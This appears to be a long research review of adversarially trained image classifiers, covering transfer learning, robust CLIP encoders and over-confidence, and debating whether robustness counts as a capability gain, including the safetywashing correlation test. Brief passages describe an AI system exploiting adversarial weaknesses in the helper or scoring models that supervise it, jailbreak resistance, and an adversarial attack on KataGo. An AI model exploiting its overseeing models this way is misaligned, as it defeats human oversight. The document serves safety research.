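| New dataset | Standard | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 65.61% | 74.18% | 77.14% | 79.43% |
| Aircraft | 37.27% | 38.79% | 41.64% | 41.83% | 39.32% |
| Cars | 44.52% | 46.15% | 47.28% | 45.58% | 40.34% |
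| Caltech-101 | 88.95% | 90.54% | 91.04% | 91.07% | 87.43% |
| Birdsnap | 48.35% | 49.19% | 47.48% | 45.38% | 37.10% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.05% | 89.57% | 87.84% | 82.54% |

At a budget of 3, the robust ResNet-50 is better than the standard one on only three of the 12 datasets: Aircraft and the two CIFAR sets. Across all four architectures, the best fixed-feature result for robust networks used a budget of 3 on the CIFAR sets and 0.25 or less on the other ten datasets. A budget of 0.25 can change every value in an ImageNet image by only about 0.16/255. A network trained to resist stronger attacks is therefore a worse starting point for most kinds of image.

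Some of the gains at small budgets may not come from robustness. With fixed features on CIFAR-100, the standard WideResNet-50-4 scores 57.68%, compared with 72.88% for the same network trained with a budget of 0.01. A budget that small should have little effect, and it changes the accuracy of the other three networks by at most about 2 points. The WideResNet-50-4 makes similar jumps on Aircraft, Birdsnap and Food, which Salman and colleagues don't explain. The cause seems more likely to be some other difference in how the standard version was trained.

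The WideResNet-50-4 is the best robust network on all ten datasets outside CIFAR, so without it the average fixed-feature gain on those ten falls from 2.6 points to 0.8. The large CIFAR gains remain, as do gains of about 3 points on Aircraft and Cars. The jump also weakens another finding by Salman and colleagues, that extra width helps robust networks transfer but not standard ones, because the widest standard network is the anomalous one.

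### Why the best budget varies

Salman and colleagues suggest that robustness and ImageNet accuracy each help transfer, but that a larger budget raises robustness and lowers ImageNet accuracy. To test this, they fixed the budget at 3 and compared six other architectures after full retraining. Among the robust networks, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% among standard versions of the same networks. The robust DenseNet-161 was 11 points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard version but more accurate on CIFAR-10 (98.67% versus 97.84%).

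"Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" suggests that the best perturbation budget ε, the size of the changes a network is trained to ignore, depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Suppose a single pixel determines the class, with a value of 0 for one class and δ for the other. A network trained to ignore changes of size ε can't separate the classes if δ is smaller than ε. Telling two bird species apart may likewise depend on details that a robust network ignores, while telling a truck from a frog does not.

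Experiments with image size provide some evidence for this. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels and must be enlarged to fit an ImageNet network, which spreads every difference over many pixels. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to that size and enlarged them again, robust networks did better than standard ones on every dataset. On Pets, a standard ResNet-50 with fixed features scored 53.98%, and a robust one trained with a budget of 1 scored 70.16%. On the original Pets images, the standard network scored 3 points higher than the robust one.

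The result also fits a simpler explanation. Enlarged pictures are blurry, and Yin and colleagues found that robust networks depend less on fine detail. The standard network's features may be good for sharp photographs but of little use without that detail. If so, the largest gains in the first table mostly reflect robustness to blur.

### When training pictures are scarce

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, tested how the benefit depends on the number of pictures available for the new task. They retrained the last layer and the last nine convolutional layers of a ResNet-50. The robust version, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, had 57.90% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for the standard one. The new tasks included Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

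| New dataset | 100 pictures, standard | 100 pictures, robust | 1,600 pictures, standard | 1,600 pictures, robust | All pictures, standard | All pictures, robust | All pictures, no ImageNet training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.49% | 51.89% | 79.74% | 83.76% | 95.36% | 95.86% | 94.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.97% | 8.54% | 37.88% | 45.64% | 78.49% | 79.24% | 79.42% |
| SVHN | 23.50% | 37.90% | 62.14% | 77.84% | 95.33% | 96.02% | 96.53% |
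| Fashion-MNIST | 66.11% | 71.80% | 85.39% | 87.58% | 94.51% | 94.72% | 93.97% |
| KMNIST | 34.29% | 51.76% | 74.06% | 84.95% | 98.07% | 98.35% | 99.01% |
| MNIST | 68.69% | 83.83% | 94.47% | 97.13% | 99.19% | 99.42% | 99.68% |

The robust network's lead over the standard one reaches 25 points on SVHN with 400 pictures. With the full datasets, the lead is less than one point on all six, and a network trained from scratch does better than both pretrained networks on four of them. The robust network is most useful when someone has a few hundred labelled pictures and can't collect more.

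Utrera and colleagues had to enlarge the small pictures in all six datasets, so blur could explain part of these gains too. Training on ImageNet with random noise instead of attacks also improved transfer over the standard network, though not as much as adversarial training did. A one-step attack during training worked almost as well as one with 20 steps.

### Results without a benefit

In an earlier experiment by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, a robust ImageNet network was less accurate than a standard one after transfer to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues attribute the difference to training against ℓ∞ attacks. Their own ℓ∞ network, with a budget of 8/255, also did worse than the standard one on the full CIFAR-100 (76.06% against 78.49%). But Salman and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained at the same ℓ∞ budget transferred better than a standard one to both CIFAR sets, so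 the type of attack can't be the whole explanation. The details of retraining probably matter too.

*Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) studied a harder kind of transfer, in which the network learns the classes from labelled pictures and has to apply them to unlabelled pictures from a different source. Starting from a robust ResNet-50 made the final network more robust but worse at generalising.

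### Large pretrained encoders

Most engineers now start from encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into features, and these encoders are trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and its training brings each picture's features close to those of its caption. It can then classify a picture without further training by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a cat", whose features are closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

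Scale alone doesn't make such an encoder robust. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that a standard CLIP model has 62.03% clean accuracy averaged over 14 datasets, but 0.05% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

The remedy that takes the least compute is to adversarially fine-tune the finished encoder, but this can make the encoder less useful in general. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) tested two encoders made this way, TeCoA and FARE. Both kept reasonably good accuracy on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A their accuracy was about 50 and 45 points below the original CLIP's. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also finds that robust CLIP models lose some clean zero-shot accuracy across 13 datasets.

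*Finetune Like You Pretrain* reduces the damage by fine-tuning on images from the web, as in CLIP's original training, and penalising large changes in the encoder's features. Clean accuracy was much higher with the penalty than without it.

*Double Visual Defense* instead used adversarial training during pretraining, on diverse data. On unaltered pictures, the resulting model, ΔCLIP, matched or beat standard CLIP models from OpenAI and the OpenCLIP project across a broad range of zero-shot tests. It was also far more robust than FARE, by about 75 points on pictures of cars. These results are the best evidence that a robust encoder can be as useful as a standard one at scale. But OpenAI trained its CLIP on a private dataset, so the comparison with that model doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The tests also measured zero-shot accuracy, so they don't settle whether the gains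 that Salman and colleagues found after retraining would hold at this scale.

The case for robust pretraining is stronger when the new task also requires robustness. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) found that a network adversarially pretrained on ImageNet produced much more robust classifiers than a standard network pretrained on a larger dataset. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) adversarially fine-tuned two standard vision transformers on five datasets, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Clean accuracy sometimes fell far below that of standard fine-tuning, and sometimes the training failed altogether.

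How engineers adapt the encoder also affects robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that encoders that were more vulnerable on ImageNet were generally also more vulnerable after training a new last layer for another task. In the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues, retraining more layers tended to erase robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* compared seven ways of fine-tuning on six datasets and found a consistent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Updating only peripheral weights, such as the constants added in each layer, gave the best balance on the CIFAR datasets, while updating attention layers worked better on harder datasets.

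A theoretical result supports making an encoder robust once and reusing it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing any weights. After adversarial pretraining, they can handle unseen tasks robustly, while standard pretraining can't achieve the best possible robustness even with unlimited pretraining tasks. The tasks use synthetic data drawn from Gaussian distributions, so the result may not hold for photographs.

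### Features that people can recognise

One explanation for the transfer gains is that robust networks learn better features. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the representation R(x), the list of numbers that a ResNet-50 computes for picture x just before its last layer. They started from one picture, x₁, and searched for a change δ that would give it the representation of a different picture, x₂:

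$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

With a standard network, the result usually still looks like x₁, even though its representation is almost the same as that of x₂. If x₁ is a dog and x₂ is a fish, the network computes nearly the same features for the fish and for a picture that any person would call a dog. With a robust network, the search turns the dog into something that resembles the fish. People can therefore recover roughly what a picture showed from the features a robust network computes for it, which is what researchers mean by an invertible representation.

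This isn't true merely because the network ignores small changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that the search matched the second picture's representation only when δ was much larger than the training budget. Inversion also worked for pictures from classes the network had never seen.

They then altered pictures to make a single number in the representation as large as possible. Maximising a given number in a robust network produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes, from different starting pictures, while the changes mostly looked meaningless with a standard network. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same contrast in gradients, which highlighted recognisable parts of the picture only in robust networks.

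Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a "human prior". People don't notice small perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them has to rely on features more like the ones people use.

### Whether recognisable features make a network more capable

Engstrom and colleagues did not measure accuracy on new tasks, so their results don't show that recognisable features are more useful. For most of the datasets Salman and colleagues used, transfer improves only at small budgets, then declines. If features become more recognisable as the budget grows, this decline is a reason to doubt that recognisable features transfer better. Features that a person can't see may still help a classifier distinguish two kinds of bird.

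Utrera and colleagues retrained a robust and a standard ResNet-50 on 3,200 CIFAR-10 pictures, then estimated which training picture had most influenced each network's answer for each test picture. The two pictures belonged to the same class 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the standard one. The robust network had apparently learned from examples that a person would find relevant. Its accuracy was only modestly higher, at 87.56% against 83.77%.

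More human-like features do help when the task is to predict human judgements. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used encoders to predict which of two pictures people would judge more similar to a third. Robust CLIP encoders matched people's choices significantly more often than standard ones did, without any training on such comparisons. The paper notes that this is unusual, because adversarial training lowers performance on unaltered pictures in most settings. An encoder can therefore get better at predicting human similarity judgements while getting worse at classifying pictures.

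### Confidence

A classifier can also be more useful if its confidence reveals when it is likely to be wrong. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with standard models of the same architectures. They define over-confidence o and under-confidence u as

$$o = \mathbb{E}[\hat z \mid \text{wrong}], \qquad u = \mathbb{E}[1-\hat z \mid \text{right}]$$

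where ẑ is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen class. Ideally both would be zero.

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, standard models were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Robust models were less confident in both cases, and so less over-confident. Under a PGD attack, standard models were on average more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Robust models were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so a user could avoid many errors by rejecting low-confidence answers.

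That advantage depends on the attack. On unaltered pictures, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in robust and standard models. On pictures altered by Square Attack, which uses random search, confidence also revealed many of the standard models' errors, and these models were sometimes more accurate than robust ones. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models are too specialised in the gradient-based attacks they were trained on.

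A model can be less over-confident than another and still be worse calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy less closely. Suppose a standard model is right on 95% of pictures, with an average confidence of 98% when right and 80% when wrong. Its overall confidence is about 97%, close to its accuracy. Suppose a robust model is right on 87%, with an average confidence of 65% when right and 40% when wrong. It is much less over-confident, but its overall confidence is about 62%, which is 25 points below its accuracy.

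Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models are consistently less over-confident but not better calibrated in general. Their table seems to favour robust models more strongly. It lists an expected calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) of 0.67 for standard models and 0.19 for robust ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The 0.67 is hard to believe, because models that are nearly always confident and usually right can't have an error that large. For the standard ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues tested, the difference was only 0.029.

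## Whether a gain in robustness counts as a gain in capability

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and it can help or hurt on unusual pictures and new tasks. AI safety researchers want to know whether these changes amount to a net gain or loss in general capability, because a more capable system makes fewer accidental mistakes but can do more harm if someone misuses it or if people lose control of it. If research on robustness also made AI systems more capable in general, it might not reduce risk on balance.

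### Capabilities externalities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide to reducing existential risks, those that could permanently limit humanity's potential. It uses "general capabilities" for abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. A capabilities externality is an increase in these abilities as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal.

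Hendrycks and Mazeika give an example with three models, shown here with invented numbers. Models A and B both classify 76% of unaltered pictures correctly, but under attack A gets none right and B gets 40%. Model C also gets 40% under attack, but classifies 82% of unaltered pictures correctly. B and C are equally good if judged only by robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack. Hendrycks and Mazeika think B is the clearer improvement in safety, because C is also more capable in general, which could be helpful or harmful.

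Hendrycks and Mazeika take their main real examples from language models. Developers train these models on people's choices between answers, which some researchers describe as teaching the models human values. But people prefer smarter models, so the training can also make the models more capable. Work on truthfulness has a similar side effect, because one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

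Capabilities research can also improve safety. Pretraining, for example, makes models more accurate and has also improved several measures of robustness. A method should therefore get credit for safety only if it improves safety more than ordinary progress would have. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that raise a system's safety disproportionately compared with its other attributes.

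To distinguish safety gains from capability gains, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves the safety goal and whether it can also be used to raise a measure of general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy. They apply this to anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike its training data. More accurate standard ImageNet models tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without changing accuracy much.

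### The argument that robustness is separate from capability

One reason to want robust models is that AI systems may come to supervise each other. In a co-written post from the "Pragmatic AI Safety" series, Hendrycks describes a model that scores actions by how well they fit human values, and a second system that searches for high-scoring actions. If the scoring model has adversarial examples, the search may settle on an action that scores well but people would reject. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that most plans for aligning advanced AI rely on helper models that the main system might exploit. Hendrycks considers vision a good place to study the problem because gradient-based attacks on vision models are already extremely strong.

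The argument that this research improves safety without adding capability has three premises:

1. General capability is broad average performance on typical inputs, and ImageNet accuracy is a reasonable measure of it for image classifiers.
2. Work on adversarial robustness does not raise ImageNet accuracy.
3. Greater adversarial robustness reduces risk.

Defining capability as average performance deliberately leaves out the worst case. Ren and colleagues support this definition with two analogies. A person who becomes more resistant to poison does not become more intelligent. A program that survives "fuzzing", in which testers feed it many malformed inputs, does not become faster or easier to use.

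ImageNet accuracy is a convenient measure of average performance because standard models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on many other tasks. It is less reliable for comparing robust models with standard ones, because some robust models transfer better despite their lower ImageNet accuracy.

According to Hendrycks, nearly all robustness methods for vision do not improve clean accuracy, and adversarial training reduces it dramatically. The controlled experiments by Salman and colleagues and by Hou and Liu support this. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls the loss a "robustness tax" and notes that DensePure, a leading defence in 2022, had 84% clean accuracy on ImageNet, which a standard model had reached in 2018.

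Whether a robustness method raises accuracy can depend on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training, which uses extra pictures, improved both clean and robust accuracy over robust training without them. By that comparison, the network is like model C. But its clean accuracy was still lower than that of a standard network trained on the same extra pictures, so robust self-training did not produce a more accurate classifier than developers could already build.

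Robust models should be compared with standard networks here because the concern is that safety research will speed up progress in general capabilities. A robust model that is still less accurate than existing standard models does little to advance those capabilities. Reducing the accuracy loss from adversarial training is therefore not a capabilities externality in itself, but it would become one if robust training started to produce better classifiers than standard training.

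The conclusion needs the premise that the change reduces risk, because a change can leave capability unchanged without making anyone safer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark can be unrelated to capability and still be a poor measure of safety.

Hendrycks gives reasons to doubt that current robustness research reduces risk much. Most of it concerns particular kinds of small perturbation, while real attackers may use large distortions or methods nobody anticipated. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that attackers can rotate a picture or place a patch on an object, and cites evidence that robustness to one kind of attack can reduce robustness to another. The accuracy loss is also an obstacle, because people may not use a safety measure that makes a product noticeably worse.

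The argument is therefore fairly strong on whether adversarial training makes image classifiers more capable, but weaker on how much safety it adds. Unlike a standard classifier, an adversarially trained one can resist changes of 4/255, but it is uncertain how much this resistance would help a model that has to supervise another AI system.

### The argument that robustness is a capability

Some AI safety researchers argue that a gain in robustness is a gain in capability. Their reasoning is that a classifier's job is to return the right label, and a wrong label is an error whether or not an attacker caused it, so training that removes such errors makes the classifier better at its job. A stronger, critical view is that adversarial training is mainly a way to boost capabilities, since developers find a model's mistakes and train the model until it stops making them.

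Ren and colleagues summarise two arguments. One is that insufficient robustness has held back self-driving cars, so making them more robust would make them more capable. The other is that a robust model must have better internal representations and generalise to harder situations, which is the essence of intelligence.

Resistance to small perturbations doesn't imply better generalisation overall. Robust networks have features that people find easier to recognise, but they generalise worse to ordinary test images, and those trained against ℓ2 attacks usually rely more on backgrounds.

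The argument about errors is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how often attacks happen. Take RobustBench's standard ResNet-50, with 76.52% clean accuracy, and Salman and colleagues' robust one, with 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% robust accuracy at 4/255. Suppose that every attack on the standard network succeeds, and that a share a of all pictures are attacked. The robust network makes fewer errors overall if

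$$0.6402(1-a) + 0.3496a > 0.7652(1-a)$$

which requires a to be above about 26%. Few classifiers face attacks that often. If every error counts equally, adversarial training makes this network worse in most ordinary uses.

Someone could still prefer the robust network because errors under attack do more damage. An attacker can choose when an error happens and what it is, and can repeat an attack that works. This is a good reason to value robustness, but it concerns the harm errors cause, not how well the network performs on average.

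### Usefulness and general capability

Supporters of robustness research similarly argue that a robust system isn't more generally capable just because a company may be able to sell it where it could not sell a fragile one. A bank with a stronger vault is more valuable to its customers, but it is no better at choosing investments. If "capability" covered everything that makes a product more useful, it would cover almost any safety feature that customers want, and researchers could no longer use the word to separate safety from capability.

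This answers the claim that robustness is a general capability by definition, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about risk, because a more reliable product can bring in money and encourage companies to deploy AI sooner. Supporters accept that this effect exists but think it is much smaller than that of working on capabilities directly. That seems plausible for image classifiers, although none of the experiments on adversarial training measures it. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the related objection that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead to earlier deployment. They reply that few companies had credible safety efforts at the time, but that the field should watch for the problem in future.

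People who agree about what adversarial training does to a classifier can still disagree about whether to call the result a capability gain, because they worry about different spillovers. Those worried about technical spillovers ask whether the training method would help someone build a more accurate or more intelligent system, while those worried about commercial spillovers ask whether robustness would make existing systems easier to sell.

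Even a real externality might be worth accepting. Let s be the safety gain from a project, c its contribution to general capabilities, and X the harm from each unit of c:

$$\text{net benefit} = s - Xc$$

A project with s = 1 and c = 0 has a net benefit of 1. A project that takes the same effort but has s = 10 and c = 1 has a net benefit of 10 − X, which is better if X is below 9. Researchers who take this view think avoiding every externality would mean giving up realistic ways to make AI safer in return for very small delays in its development.

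Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, and say that more cautious researchers could try to avoid advancing capabilities at all. A literal ratio would be a poor guide, because a project with a tiny safety gain and no effect on capabilities would have an infinite ratio. The practical case for avoiding capability gains altogether is that a simple rule leaves researchers less room to rationalize. It is hard to estimate whether an advance is worth the risk, and researchers under competitive pressure can easily persuade themselves that a profitable one is.

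The choice between these policies makes little difference for ordinary adversarial training of image classifiers. If clean accuracy falls, c is zero or negative by that measure, and both policies permit the work. They would conflict over a method that improved robust accuracy and also beat the best standard classifiers on clean images.

### The correlation test

Ren and colleagues think verbal arguments like these are unreliable because people can find equally plausible ones on both sides. They propose measuring whether more capable models also get better safety scores. They are concerned about "safetywashing", which means presenting an improvement in capabilities as an advance in safety. If a larger model automatically scores higher on a "safety" benchmark, its developer can claim progress on safety without doing any safety work.

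The test has three steps:

1. Give each model a capabilities score.
2. Measure the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher numbers meaning safer.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two scores. This ranks the models by each score and compares the rankings. It is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if one order is the reverse of the other, and near zero if the rankings are unrelated.

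For language models, the capabilities score combines results from 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues put the results on a common scale and take the weighted sum on which the models differ most. For chat models, this score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. For image classifiers, they use ImageNet accuracy.

They treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks for chat models have an average pairwise correlation of 67.5%.

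Scores on ImageNet-A, the set of difficult but unaltered photographs, had a correlation of 97.9% with ImageNet accuracy, but accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 had a correlation of −41.8%. Ren and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-A now mostly measures general capability, while accuracy under PGD measures something distinct.

The ImageNet-A result is convincing but limited. Hendrycks and Basart helped create that dataset, so they are classifying their own benchmark as a test of capability. But the result shows only that better classifiers do better on hard photographs, not whether they resist adversarial perturbations.

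Language models showed a similar split. Scores on three older benchmarks of adversarially chosen or altered text had correlations of 45.8% to 81.5% with capability. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to make a chat model give harmful answers, had correlations of −28.4% to −42.8% with capability, so more capable models tended to resist them slightly less well. Hendrycks also notes that training text models on adversarial examples written by people seems to improve their general capabilities, unlike training on most automated attacks.

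### Which classifiers produced the negative correlation

The models behind the −41.8% figure had very different training budgets, as Ren and colleagues' appendix shows, so the figure doesn't by itself show that more capable classifiers are less robust. The appendix lists 64 models, 58 of them from Salman and colleagues. The main text gives the total as 63, which matches the list if we leave out one ResNet-50 with no adversarial training.

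| Training | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Standard | 1 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.01 to 1 | 28 |
| ℓ2, budget 3 or 5 | 14 |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.5/255 to 2/255 | 9 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255 | 9 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 3 |

Only three of the models were trained against attacks as strong as the one in the test. Two-thirds were trained against ℓ2 attacks, most of them very weak. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 8/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of about 12.2, which is more than twice the largest ℓ2 budget on the list and over 1,200 times the smallest. Many of these models probably get almost every attacked picture wrong, in which case much of the ranking would depend on tiny differences between very low scores.

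A larger training budget lowers a network's clean accuracy and usually raises its accuracy under a strong attack. Pooling models trained with different budgets can therefore also produce a negative correlation between the two scores by itself, even if larger networks do better on both.

Suppose researchers train a small, a medium and a large network at each of three ℓ∞ budgets, then attack all nine at 8/255. Each cell gives invented figures for clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

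| Training budget | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64%, 1% | 72%, 2% | 75%, 3% |
| 4/255 | 53%, 10% | 63%, 14% | 68%, 17% |
| 8/255 | 42%, 18% | 54%, 24% | 61%, 28% |

In every row, a larger network has higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy, so the correlation at each budget is 100%. For all nine networks together, we rank them by each score and take the difference d between each network's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 188, which gives

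$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 188}{9\times 80} \approx -0.57$$

The pooled correlation is −57%, although increasing scale always helped. Someone who looked only at the pooled figure could wrongly conclude that larger networks are less robust.

The example doesn't prove that the real correlation would be positive at a fixed budget. Ren and colleagues don't report that correlation, and the real list mixes two norms and many architectures. But other results suggest it would often be positive. The most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench also have higher clean accuracy than the average robust model there. On ImageNet at 4/255, the much larger AdvXL model has higher clean and robust accuracy than Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50.

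Part of any positive relationship between robust and clean accuracy arises because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Ren and colleagues identify a similar problem with the Brier score, which measures how close a model's probabilities are to the right answers. The score mixes calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy among ImageNet models is 98.5%, compared with 15.2% for a measure of calibration error alone. They recommend benchmarks that, like this one, remove the influence of general capability.

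Similarly, we can divide a model's robust accuracy by its clean accuracy to find the share of correctly classified pictures that stay correct under attack. For Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, this is 34.96/64.02, or about 55%. For the AdvXL model, it is about 71/84, or 85%. If the share had stayed at 55%, the AdvXL model's robust accuracy would be about 46% instead of 71%, so most of its advantage in robust accuracy doesn't come from its higher clean accuracy. The two models differ in size, data and training method, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

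The ImageNet-A and PGD correlations are also hard to compare because they come from different sets of models. For ImageNet-A, Ren and colleagues used 63 standard models, including small ResNets and large transformers pretrained on huge datasets. For PGD, they used mostly convolutional networks with different amounts of adversarial training. Some of the difference between 97.9% and −41.8% could therefore come from the choice of models. Running PGD on the standard models wouldn't resolve this, because most would probably score close to zero.

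Ren and colleagues are right that an intuitive argument needs checking against data, but their test still requires a judgement about which models to compare. A fairer test for vision models would use one attack, compare only models with the same training budget, and report a separate correlation for each budget.

### Correlation and the effect of training

We also can't infer from a correlation across models how making a particular model more robust would affect its clean accuracy. In the invented table, clean and robust accuracy rise together within each row, where every network has the same adversarial training budget. But increasing the budget for a single network raises its robust accuracy and lowers its clean accuracy.

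The test is better suited to predicting whether a safety problem will go away as models improve. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety score rises reliably with capability, researchers should work instead on problems that will persist. They would apply the same reasoning to robustness if a widely used defence made it improve with scale.

Whether scale makes image classifiers robust seems to depend on the training method. Scale without adversarial training has not been enough, since standard CLIP models have almost no adversarial robustness. With adversarial training, larger networks and more data have greatly increased robust accuracy, though Bartoldson and colleagues expect the gains to level off on CIFAR-10.

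Great skill at a narrow task does not guarantee robustness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. They chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. They give a subjective estimate of 35% for the chance that adversarial robustness will never be solved, where "solved" means that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

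To find out whether robustness work adds capability, researchers need to apply a method to a model and measure both robustness and capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Experiments that train the same network with and without an attacker do this. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost about 12 points of clean accuracy when they trained it adversarially at 4/255. That drop is better evidence than the −41.8% correlation for the claim that ordinary adversarial training does not make a classifier more capable, as measured on ImageNet. Ren and colleagues' conclusion about PGD may therefore be right, even though their correlation gives it little support.

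### Three cases that test the definitions

AdvProp made large ImageNet classifiers slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures, which is a gain in capability by any of the definitions above. But the branch of the network that AdvProp keeps after training probably has almost no adversarial robustness, so this result doesn't show that making a classifier more robust makes it more capable.

AdvProp shows that a technique from robustness research can increase capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", and by that wording PGD training has a capabilities externality, because AdvProp uses PGD to generate its training images. The externality looks small, because AdvProp requires a lot of compute and larger datasets have raised accuracy much further.

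An engineer might choose a robust ImageNet network with slightly lower clean accuracy because it transfers better to a new set of pictures. This network is less capable if capability means ImageNet accuracy, but it could be more capable if capability means performance across a broad range of tasks. The broader definition is closer to what Hendrycks and Mazeika mean, so a study that measures only ImageNet accuracy could miss an externality.

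But the networks that transfer best are usually barely robust, so this case is also only weak evidence that substantial robustness and general capability rise together. To check for an externality, researchers would need to test a method on several new tasks at the budget they intend to use.

Suppose a car maker can choose between a standard and a robust classifier for reading road signs. The standard one misreads 0.5% of ordinary signs and 90% of signs that carry an attacker's sticker. The robust one misreads 0.6% of ordinary signs and 20% of those with stickers. If 100 signs in every 10 million carry such a sticker, the robust classifier makes 70 fewer errors on those signs and about 10,000 more on the rest.

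The robust classifier is slightly less capable when measured by average accuracy. It may still be the safer choice for a self-driving car, because an attacker can target a stop sign at a dangerous junction, while the car may recover from many ordinary errors when it reads the sign again in the next video frame. Regulators may also allow only the robust version on the road. Its robustness would then have great commercial value without being a gain in general capability.

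If harmless stickers and graffiti were common on signs, an ordinary test set should include signs that have them. Classifying these signs correctly could then raise average accuracy, so the same improvement would count as a gain in capability. The distinction between safety and capability therefore depends on where people use the classifier as well as on how it works.

Adversarial training at the usual budgets may not help much with either kind of sticker, because a sticker changes a small part of the picture by a large amount and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only small changes to each pixel value. The car maker would have to train and test against stickers, and measure accuracy on ordinary signs before and after, to know whether the robust classifier was safer, more capable or both.
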